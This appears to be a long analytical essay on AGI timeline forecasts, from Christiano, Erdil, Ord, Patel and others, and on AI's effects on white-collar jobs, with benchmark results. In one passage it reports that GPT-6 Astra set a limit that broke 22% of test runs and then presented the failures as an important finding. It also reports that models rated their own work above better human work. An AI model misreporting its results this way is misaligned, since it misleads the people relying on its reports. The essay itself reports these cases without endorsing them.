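He reasons partly from AI's progress in mathematics. In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need more computing power, but points out that companies are putting much more money and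 attention into automating it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he expects much faster gains in AI's abilities within the next year or two. The analogy is weakest for experiments, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works.

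Christiano's estimates of AI risk are better known than his forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and considerably above 10% if companies go as fast as they can. These estimates depend on how well people can control advanced AI as well as when it arrives, so a reader could accept his dates and still reject his view of the risk.

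His agreement with the AI Futures Project is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Both are reacting partly to the same METR report, and Mother Jones notes that the people who fear an AI takeover form a small community. Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi and belongs to the same community, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks many of them should have updated their forecasts months ago, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was going.

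Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project much more about probability than about evidence. A forecast that drops from 60% to 40% makes for a very different headline because it crosses 50%, but the change is only 20 points. He advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, since small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

The group's November dates were still its latest in early December. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The group's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns of this kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the delay as a step in the right direction but repeated the group's call for a pause. The group's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone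 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

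## Ege Erdil's forecast of full automation around 2040

Ege Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project mainly about whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips. He wrote his main case for long timelines in 2025, while he was a researcher at Epoch AI. In a November 2026 interview with Patel, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

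Those numbers cover two routes to full automation. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation almost at once, Erdil assigns up to ten percentage points of probability to each of the next two years, but fewer than three to each year from 2029 to 2040. The early probability comes from a possible burst of progress inside an AI company, and the later probability comes mostly from AI gradually taking over the wider economy. His median should therefore move past 2040 if no explosion has happened by 2029.

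While Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots doing simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### The 2025 case and what has overtaken it

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance within ten. His median has since moved about five years earlier. The shift is larger if his newer forecast of "full automation" also includes physical jobs.

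Erdil measured progress by revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. Scaling that up to the world economy gives about $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when AI revenue would reach that level. If sales at NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at their average rate, they would reach it in seven or eight years.

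Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his central forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes eight and a half, and all seven together take 26 years.

So far, AI companies' revenue growth has sped up instead. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months. He expected it to be running at more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. The companies would get there in early 2029 if revenue kept doubling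 every four months, or in 2034 if growth slowed by 30% with each doubling. Erdil's method now gives a much earlier date than it did, and most of the wait until 2034 comes from an assumed slowdown that hasn't started.

Erdil also expected chips to earn no more than before, about $10,000 a year for computing power equal to one NVIDIA H100, a 2022 model. According to Wiblin, the world's supply of computing power triples every year. Revenue at the two companies has grown much faster, so revenue per chip has probably risen. The rent for an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026.

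Erdil's prediction about costs has fared a little better. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some of the things people do most easily are very hard for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at researching a report. He inferred that AI would lose its advantage in speed and cost as it took on more human kinds of work. Wiblin, who had argued in January that AI was becoming uneconomical, changed his mind after Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a person's, even as the tasks grew longer. But those are software tasks, where the paradox implies that AI should stay cheap, and nobody has shown that it also stays cheap for work like running an office.

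Erdil conceded in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 Epoch AI discussion, that his predictions from November 2023 had been too pessimistic about mathematics.

### Experiments need chips

Erdil's main argument against an intelligence explosion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.
2. Automating the researchers multiplies their work but leaves the stock of chips as it was.
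3. More research work cannot make up for missing experiments.
4. Automating the researchers therefore speeds up progress only a little.

Nearly everyone accepts the first two premises. The dispute is over the third, and a standard formula from economics shows how much depends on it:

speed of progress = (½R^s + ½C^s)^(1/s)

Here R is the amount of research work and C is the computing power, each set to 1 today, and s measures how well one can replace the other. The more negative s is, the less well they do so. When s is close to 0, the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used to interpret METR's findings. The table keeps computing power fixed.

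| How well research work replaces chips | Speed with 10 times the research work | Speed with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (s close to 0) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Poorly (s = −0.5) | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Very poorly (s = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The three cases don't differ much at ten times the work, which is roughly the uplift Anthropic's staff report today. At a thousand times the work, one case is an intelligence explosion and another is a doubling. We therefore can't tell which case we are in from the acceleration METR measured, because the cases diverge only at levels of automation that no company has reached.

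Wiblin sets out the case for a tight computing bottleneck, though he thinks nobody knows how tight it is. He infers from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model that the company considers computing power a much more important input than staff. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress, but this is hard to interpret because AI problems were getting harder over the same years.

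People who expect automated research in 2027 reply that a better researcher also picks better experiments, so good research taste has the same effect as having more chips. They can also point out that METR found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months. Erdil answers that many of the most important software discoveries seem to work only on large models. If so, even a researcher with excellent taste could not find them through thousands of small experiments.

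Erdil wrote in 2025 that his arguments were "not very strong", and that if they failed, a software-only explosion was about as likely as not. He gave a 10% chance that within the next decade, AI software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. His current estimate of 10–20% covers only three years. The two events are defined differently, but he clearly takes the possibility more seriously now.

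### Each advance is harder to find than the last

If researchers make the easy discoveries first, they need ever more work to keep up the same pace. Wiblin describes an AI researcher who spent a year of a doctorate on work that would take an afternoon with today's tools. Progress in AI stayed roughly steady over the decade that brought this roughly 365-fold gain in productivity. It could likewise stay steady if AI automates research, because the extra work would go into harder problems.

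Whether this stops an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback loop, meaning how much further improvement each improvement brings. Suppose the strength is 0.5. An improvement of 1 from outside the loop leads AI to add 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. For any strength f below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f). At 1 or above, the total has no limit, so an explosion is possible.

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining, so it would add only 11–25% to the progress that comes from people and new chips. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the one before,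 and their model implies that AI ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's case relied partly on the lack of any sign that progress was speeding up, but METR reported one two months later. Its best guess was that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%, far more than 11–25%. This doesn't directly test the loop, because a good new tool can bring a large one-off gain even if the loop is weak. Hyperdimensional reports that some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power that is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. However, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

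Patel instead replies that people overlook easy ideas for years. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In Patel's essay of 13 November, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that tries every combination of known ideas might find many other overlooked ones. This would make the first year of automated research unusually productive, but fewer of these ideas would remain as AI found them, so Patel's argument supports a burst of progress better than a lasting explosion.

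### Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over

AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check. A model attempts a coding or mathematics problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training reinforces whatever worked. Most jobs have no such check. If skill at checkable tasks does not carry over, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager, and most remote work would still need people. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord says that an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. AI's poor results in trials at running real shops fit this argument.

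Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but argues that narrow skill is enough to get started because AI research is a task whose results can be checked. Researchers can measure how well a new model predicts unseen text, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The methods they find also tend to work on other tasks. For example, the transformer was built for translation but turned out to be good at writing and making images. Kokotajlo likewise expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear once AI is doing the research.

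Cindy Wu objects that choosing the measure is most of the work, because someone has to turn a vague aim such as good judgement into a score that a model can't cheat, and supply training data for it. Patel replies by citing a study of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The study, by the Princeton student Jerry Han, found that better data explain more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs do. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and from artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without knowing any other profession, so an AI could too. This answers Wu well for pretraining but is less convincing for a skill like running a café, because filtering text does not give a model the experience of running one.

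Ord adds that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI might start work like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and trust that senior jobs require. He thinks it could need six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. That would delay full automation, Erdil's milestone, but not the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

### The limit on chip supply

AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to phones, games consoles and personal computers. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of the world's output of processors and memory by 2030. After that, the supply of chips for AI can grow only about as fast as total chip production, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by 20% a year. If better chip designs add another 40%, AI's computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead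 of threefold, and a hundredfold increase would take almost nine years instead of four.

In 2025, Erdil assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as human brains do for the same work, and he used the world's eight billion brains as his benchmark. He estimated that all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million brains.

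| Growth in computing power | Matches all human brains | Reaches ten times that |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year throughout | late 2031 | early 2034 |
| Threefold until 2030, then 1.7-fold | early 2034 | 2038 |

Erdil projected that after 20 years, in 2045, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. On these assumptions, AI would get there in 2038 even with the slowdown. However, the estimate of a brain's computing power is very uncertain, and someone would have to pay for all those chips.

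People who expect a SAR in 2027 or 2028 can accept the whole argument, because the shortage would come too late to affect their forecast, and the feedback loop they expect also improves software on chips that companies already have. The shortage matters most if automated research hasn't arrived by 2030, because the years after that would then be less productive than the years before. That is a good reason for a forecast to have a long tail.

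### Where the two sides differ

In his July review, Wiblin named four open questions that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years.

| Question | Answer that favours 2028 | Answer that favours 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|
| How many skills does AI need to improve itself unaided? | Great coding and passable judgement, in huge numbers | Everything the best researchers can do |
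| Do models lack something essential, such as original insight or learning from few examples? | No | Yes, and current training can't easily supply it |
| How far does training on checkable tasks carry over? | Far enough to reach human level at messy work | Not far |
| How much faster does automated research go? | Ten or twenty times | About twice |

Modest disagreements on each question can produce very different forecasts. Suppose a fast explosion required the first answer to all four questions, and the questions were independent. Someone who gave each of those answers an 85% chance would put the chance of an explosion at 52%, while someone who gave each a 65% chance would put it at 18%. These results are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, respectively, though neither of them calculated it this way and the questions do overlap.

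Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about the order in which AI will automate work. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research first, then use it to acquire the abilities it still lacks. Mowshowitz agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that can do all white-collar work. Erdil thinks research involves as much messy detail as other jobs, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He expects explosive growth eventually, but only once AI has spread through the economy and can help produce more chips and data as well as ideas.

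Wiblin's own view falls between theirs. In July he could imagine fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028, but he still saw a real chance that takeoff would last until the mid-2030s. Some of his evidence is already outdated. Like Ord, he had attributed the jump with Mythos to the one-off effect of a bigger model, but METR's later analysis, which included newer models, found a lasting acceleration. That makes a useful speed-up from AI more likely, but the four questions remain open.

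### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord thinks it is a mistake to pick a side. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he points out that well-informed people from different fields still disagree about when AI will transform the world. Anyone with a narrow forecast must believe they see the evidence more clearly than most of these people. Many of these people also have wide forecasts. Early in 2026, for example, Kokotajlo put a 28% chance on top-expert-level AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later.

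Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that at least doubles the rate of scientific progress. He had not changed the median by July.

Ord argues that a wide range of possible dates doesn't justify planning around the most convenient one. He thinks governments should prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready, while other people work on treaties and institutions that take a decade to build. A five-year project might lose 20% or even half of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it would still be worth doing if it was otherwise ten times as useful as a quick one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts the wide range but disagrees about the planning, arguing that work aimed at short timelines usually stays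 useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early.

Ord's reasoning supports a wide range of dates better than it supports a median of 2038. Kokotajlo now gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a little over a 50% chance and Erdil gives it about 20%, so a person who trusted them equally would give it at least 35%. When Ord wrote, he gave transformative AI only about a 20% chance within five years. The milestones differ, but taking other experts seriously also means updating when they change their forecasts, as several did in November.

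### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was the best-known advocate of the view that AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Around then, his median forecast for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person was 2032. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

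Patel changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks AI can take over AI research without being able to learn as an employee does, and that automated research will then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects that progress to include continual learning. He did not claim that anyone had already solved it, and eleven days later he was still saying that GPT-6 could not be his video editor.

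METR's report and the AI companies' own figures were part of his reason, but he gave most weight to the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI did this kind of work through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields. He expects these strengths to be even more useful in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company is mostly satisfied if a new method makes its models better.

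Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply, because AI companies have made most of their recent progress without much new theory. AI's progress in mathematics also shows that a model's weakness at a checkable task can disappear within two or three years. So it is risky to infer from AI's current failures at research that automation must be a decade away.

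But Patel's comparison with mathematics, like Christiano's, is weakest on experiments. A training method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Mathematics also had a long list of precisely stated problems, while an AI researcher has to decide what to measure. Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI will soon be excellent at well-defined research problems. For AI to match top experts in every field by 2030, Patel also needs chips not to limit the experiments and ideas not to run out too fast. The breakthroughs in mathematics are no evidence about chips and little evidence about how long the ideas will last.

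## The US labour market and the case for continued human employment

AI has not yet caused mass layoffs of American office workers, but employers may be creating fewer office jobs than they once would have. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if past growth had continued. The shortfall equals just under 1% of all American jobs.

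In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They estimate that if white-collar employment had continued its 2005–2019 growth, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, rather than the actual figure of about 31.9 million. The gap is mostly due to companies hiring fewer people, rather than laying workers off.

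The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline years. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had earlier found a gap twice as large. He looked at finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, where employment grew 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019. By early 2026, employment in these industries was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend. A 2005–2019 baseline includes the financial crisis, so it gives a flatter trend and a smaller gap. The two estimates probably also cover slightly different industries.

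Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. Levanon replies that over-hiring was mainly a problem in technology, and that the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. Levanon also argues that a gap left by a temporary shock would close over time, whereas this one is widening. But the trend line rises by about 650,000 jobs a year, so the gap would widen even if employment stood still. Any lasting slowdown in white-collar growth, whatever its cause, would also widen it.

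The timing is also evidence against AI being the main cause, at least at first. White-collar employment began to fall in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when most companies were only experimenting with it. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests the causes are a mix of over-hiring, streamlined work and cost-cutting in anticipation of savings from AI. That last cause is hard to detect, because a company that expects AI to do the work next year may stop hiring before AI has done any of it.

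Output in these industries kept growing while employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI could explain why each worker now produces more, but companies may also have learned that they didn't need some of their workers. AI has probably caused some of the shortfall, and more of it recently than in 2023, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

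RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend, mainly on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. But Levanon's version of the calculation uses public employment figures, so anyone can repeat it with a different trend.

### Young workers

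If companies save money by not hiring, people looking for their first job should suffer most. The best-known evidence that they do is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not suffer a similar fall. The economists controlled for company-wide shocks, so a bad year at one employer doesn't explain the result.

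Other figures show a similar pattern. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. At large public technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 halved between January 2023 and July 2025, according to research by the pay-data company Pave reported in Corridor Careers' *AI is disrupting the workforce from the bottom up*. A hiring freeze could cause this drop without AI, because young employees would turn 26 and no new ones would replace them.

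By contrast, the University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026), which analysed 155 million job postings, reports that employers' demand for labour did not fall as AI spread. Entry-level jobs rose to 12.6% of all postings in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the post-pandemic boom. But OODA Loop's *AI is not just ending entry level jobs* cites a finding by the research firm Revelio Labs that entry-level postings had fallen by about 35% since January 2023. Neither figure measures how many people were hired. The two may differ partly because Revelio counted entry-level postings while Maryland measured their share of all postings, which can rise even as their number falls if other postings fall faster. The starting date may also matter, because January 2023 was near the end of a hiring boom.

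*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found an effect on pay but no detectable change in employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to identify those most exposed to AI. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023. But the effect was largest among low-paid workers and absent among top earners, which is odd because professionals use AI so much. Low wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so the end of that boom may explain some of the result.

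Edlich and Slok's finding doesn't contradict the Stanford one, because a study of whole occupations can easily miss a fall among 22-year-olds, who make up a small part of most occupations. Employers' accounts are more positive. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring leaders, 46% of those whose companies had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had cut it (Kentucky Chamber, *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026). These percentages do not show how many jobs each employer added or cut.

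Taken together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations. They don't show that it has reduced employment overall.

### Slow adoption

Most employers still make little use of AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reported in November that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found in August that only 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit from AI, a share that had stopped rising.

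Adoption takes time because a company has to connect AI to its records, decide who checks the output, and reorganise work that it designed around people. A hospital or an insurer may take years to do this even when the technology is ready. Narayanan relies on delays like these when he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

But today's figures come from a period when AI could rarely finish a job to a professional standard, so they are weak evidence of how fast companies would adopt AI that could. New companies can also build around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Strong AGI could do much of the reorganising itself, since writing software, documenting procedures and training staff are cognitive work.

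### How AI does at messy work

Another reason to expect people to keep their jobs is that AI is still unreliable at messy tasks, which have unclear goals, slow feedback and many open choices. The company Andon Labs tests this by giving AI models businesses to run. In 2025 it let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and letting customers talk it into discounts. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released that November, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The best model at the time turned $500 into about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

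Those models are now several generations old. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The marketing plan and first issues don't show that the business will make a profit, but the model did far more unaided than the model that ran the office shop.

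Office projects are difficult for AI partly because the information is scattered. The benchmark AA-Briefcase tests models on projects that would take people weeks and that draw on thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that someone could find only by combining several sources, which are errors a manager is less likely to notice.

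Specialist work can be just as hard for AI models. The GDPx benchmark, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November, covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. In one finance task, models must work through about 2,000 files on a private equity fund's purchase of a snack company. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model at launch completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

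In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such work still fails, because an editor would send it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

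Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. However, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, well above the best October score, and two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rate their own output above better human work, so having them check themselves would not have solved the problem.

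AI agents are similarly unreliable at everyday tasks. ShellBench, another benchmark from November, tests them on personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. The best model succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. On one task, the agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. An employer might accept this record from a tool but not from an unsupervised assistant.

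These failures may not last long. The share of projects a model gets fully right can stay near zero while the model improves a great deal, then rise quickly. Suppose each project has 20 requirements and errors are independent. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time will complete 12% of projects without a mistake, compared with 36% at 95% per requirement and 82% at 99%. A low score on a test like AA-Briefcase is therefore good evidence that AI can't do the work now, but weak evidence that it will take many years to learn.

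Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind built with experts from 83 occupations. Its 200 tasks would each take an experienced professional three to eight hours. One task is to compare a building's floor plans, cross-sections and elevations and find where the doors and windows don't match. The test gives partial credit, and the best model, Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the hardest requirements, weighted by importance. AI can therefore do a large part of many professional tasks, but someone has to find and fix what it misses or gets wrong.

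### The Remote Labor Index and GDPval

The strongest evidence that AI is overcoming these weaknesses comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. Human judges compare AI's work with the freelancer's, and a project counts as automated only if AI's version is at least as good.

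When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the 10 November leaderboard. The top score had doubled about every three months. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, but even slower progress would soon let AI automate most of the projects.

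The freelancers took 29 hours on average to complete these jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased, the opposite of the pattern METR uses to calculate time horizons. AI still couldn't do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but it finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes. So a forecaster can't assume that AI will automate all the one-day jobs before any of the one-week jobs.

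The Remote Labor Index covers only part of remote work. Every project comes with a written brief and ends with a file, so the index leaves out conversations with clients and work that lasts for months. AI does best at audio, images, reports and finding data, and worst at projects such as building designs, where many files have to be consistent with each other. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of remote workers.

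AI was also not necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median freelance price was $200 and the average was a little under $600. If Fable 5.2 used the full $150 on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $363. The client would also have to work out which 41% were acceptable, and falling AI prices won't reduce the cost of that checking. An automated judge did it poorly in July, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.25%. In one project GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

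OpenAI's GDPval gives an even higher estimate of what AI can do. OpenAI chose up to five mostly digital occupations in each of nine large sectors of the economy, favouring those with the highest total pay. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared AI's output with a human's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model matched or beat the human on just under half the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on a harder successor to GDPval with longer projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the previous Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens, the units in which models write.

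The main weakness of the original GDPval is that each task comes with all the necessary information. In most offices, finding that information is a large part of the job, which probably explains much of the gap between scores of 71% on GDPval and 3% on AA-Briefcase. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to GDPval's choice of fields, arguing that tests should cover those where the best AI is most valuable rather than those that make up most of the economy. That makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue, but GDPval's selection is better for predicting employment because far more people work in administration than in chip design.

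Hong and colleagues expect that employers can hand a task over to AI only once it reliably meets all of the task's requirements. While it meets 65% or 80% of them, a person still has to review and repair everything. Epoch AI removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. An AI that improves steadily could therefore have little effect on a job for years and then take over several of its tasks within months.

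### Jobs made of many tasks

AI that takes over a task does not usually take over the whole job. Mollick notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Accountants also calm anxious clients, managers settle quarrels, and engineers visit building sites. These workers may keep their jobs after AI has taken over most of their computer work.

When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, whether all the workers keep their jobs depends on demand. Suppose 100 people assess insurance claims, and AI takes over tasks that fill 80% of their time. Each claim now takes a fifth as much human work, so 20 people can do what 100 did. All 100 keep their jobs only if the number of claims rises fivefold. The table gives the number of people needed in other cases.

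| Share of the work AI takes over | Output per person | People needed if demand is unchanged | If demand doubles | If demand rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 80% | 5 times | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 times | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 95% | 20 times | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Lower prices may raise demand. If the price also falls by 80%, demand rises fivefold only if customers keep spending the same total amount. That could happen with software, which many small businesses would buy more of if it were cheaper. It is much less likely with insurance claims, because people don't have more car accidents when claims are cheaper to assess.

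Checking AI's work makes the job losses smaller. If checking took a fifth of the original time, each claim would need 40% as much human work as before, and 40 people would keep their jobs if demand stayed the same. But the table also shows that the number of people needed halves again when AI's share goes from 80% to 90%, so a job can survive several generations of AI with modest losses and then disappear quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

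McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of work. Only about one in seven workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management. The forecast for management is the least secure if strong AGI arrives within the decade, because it would be able to do most of what managers do at their desks.

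### Accountable people, human service and physical work

Law and custom often require a person to take responsibility for work. A lawyer answers to the court for a filing, a doctor can lose a licence, and a partner in an accounting firm signs the audit. Employers also have a practical reason to want a person responsible, because they can't discipline a model for its mistakes. In one ShellBench task, AI agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

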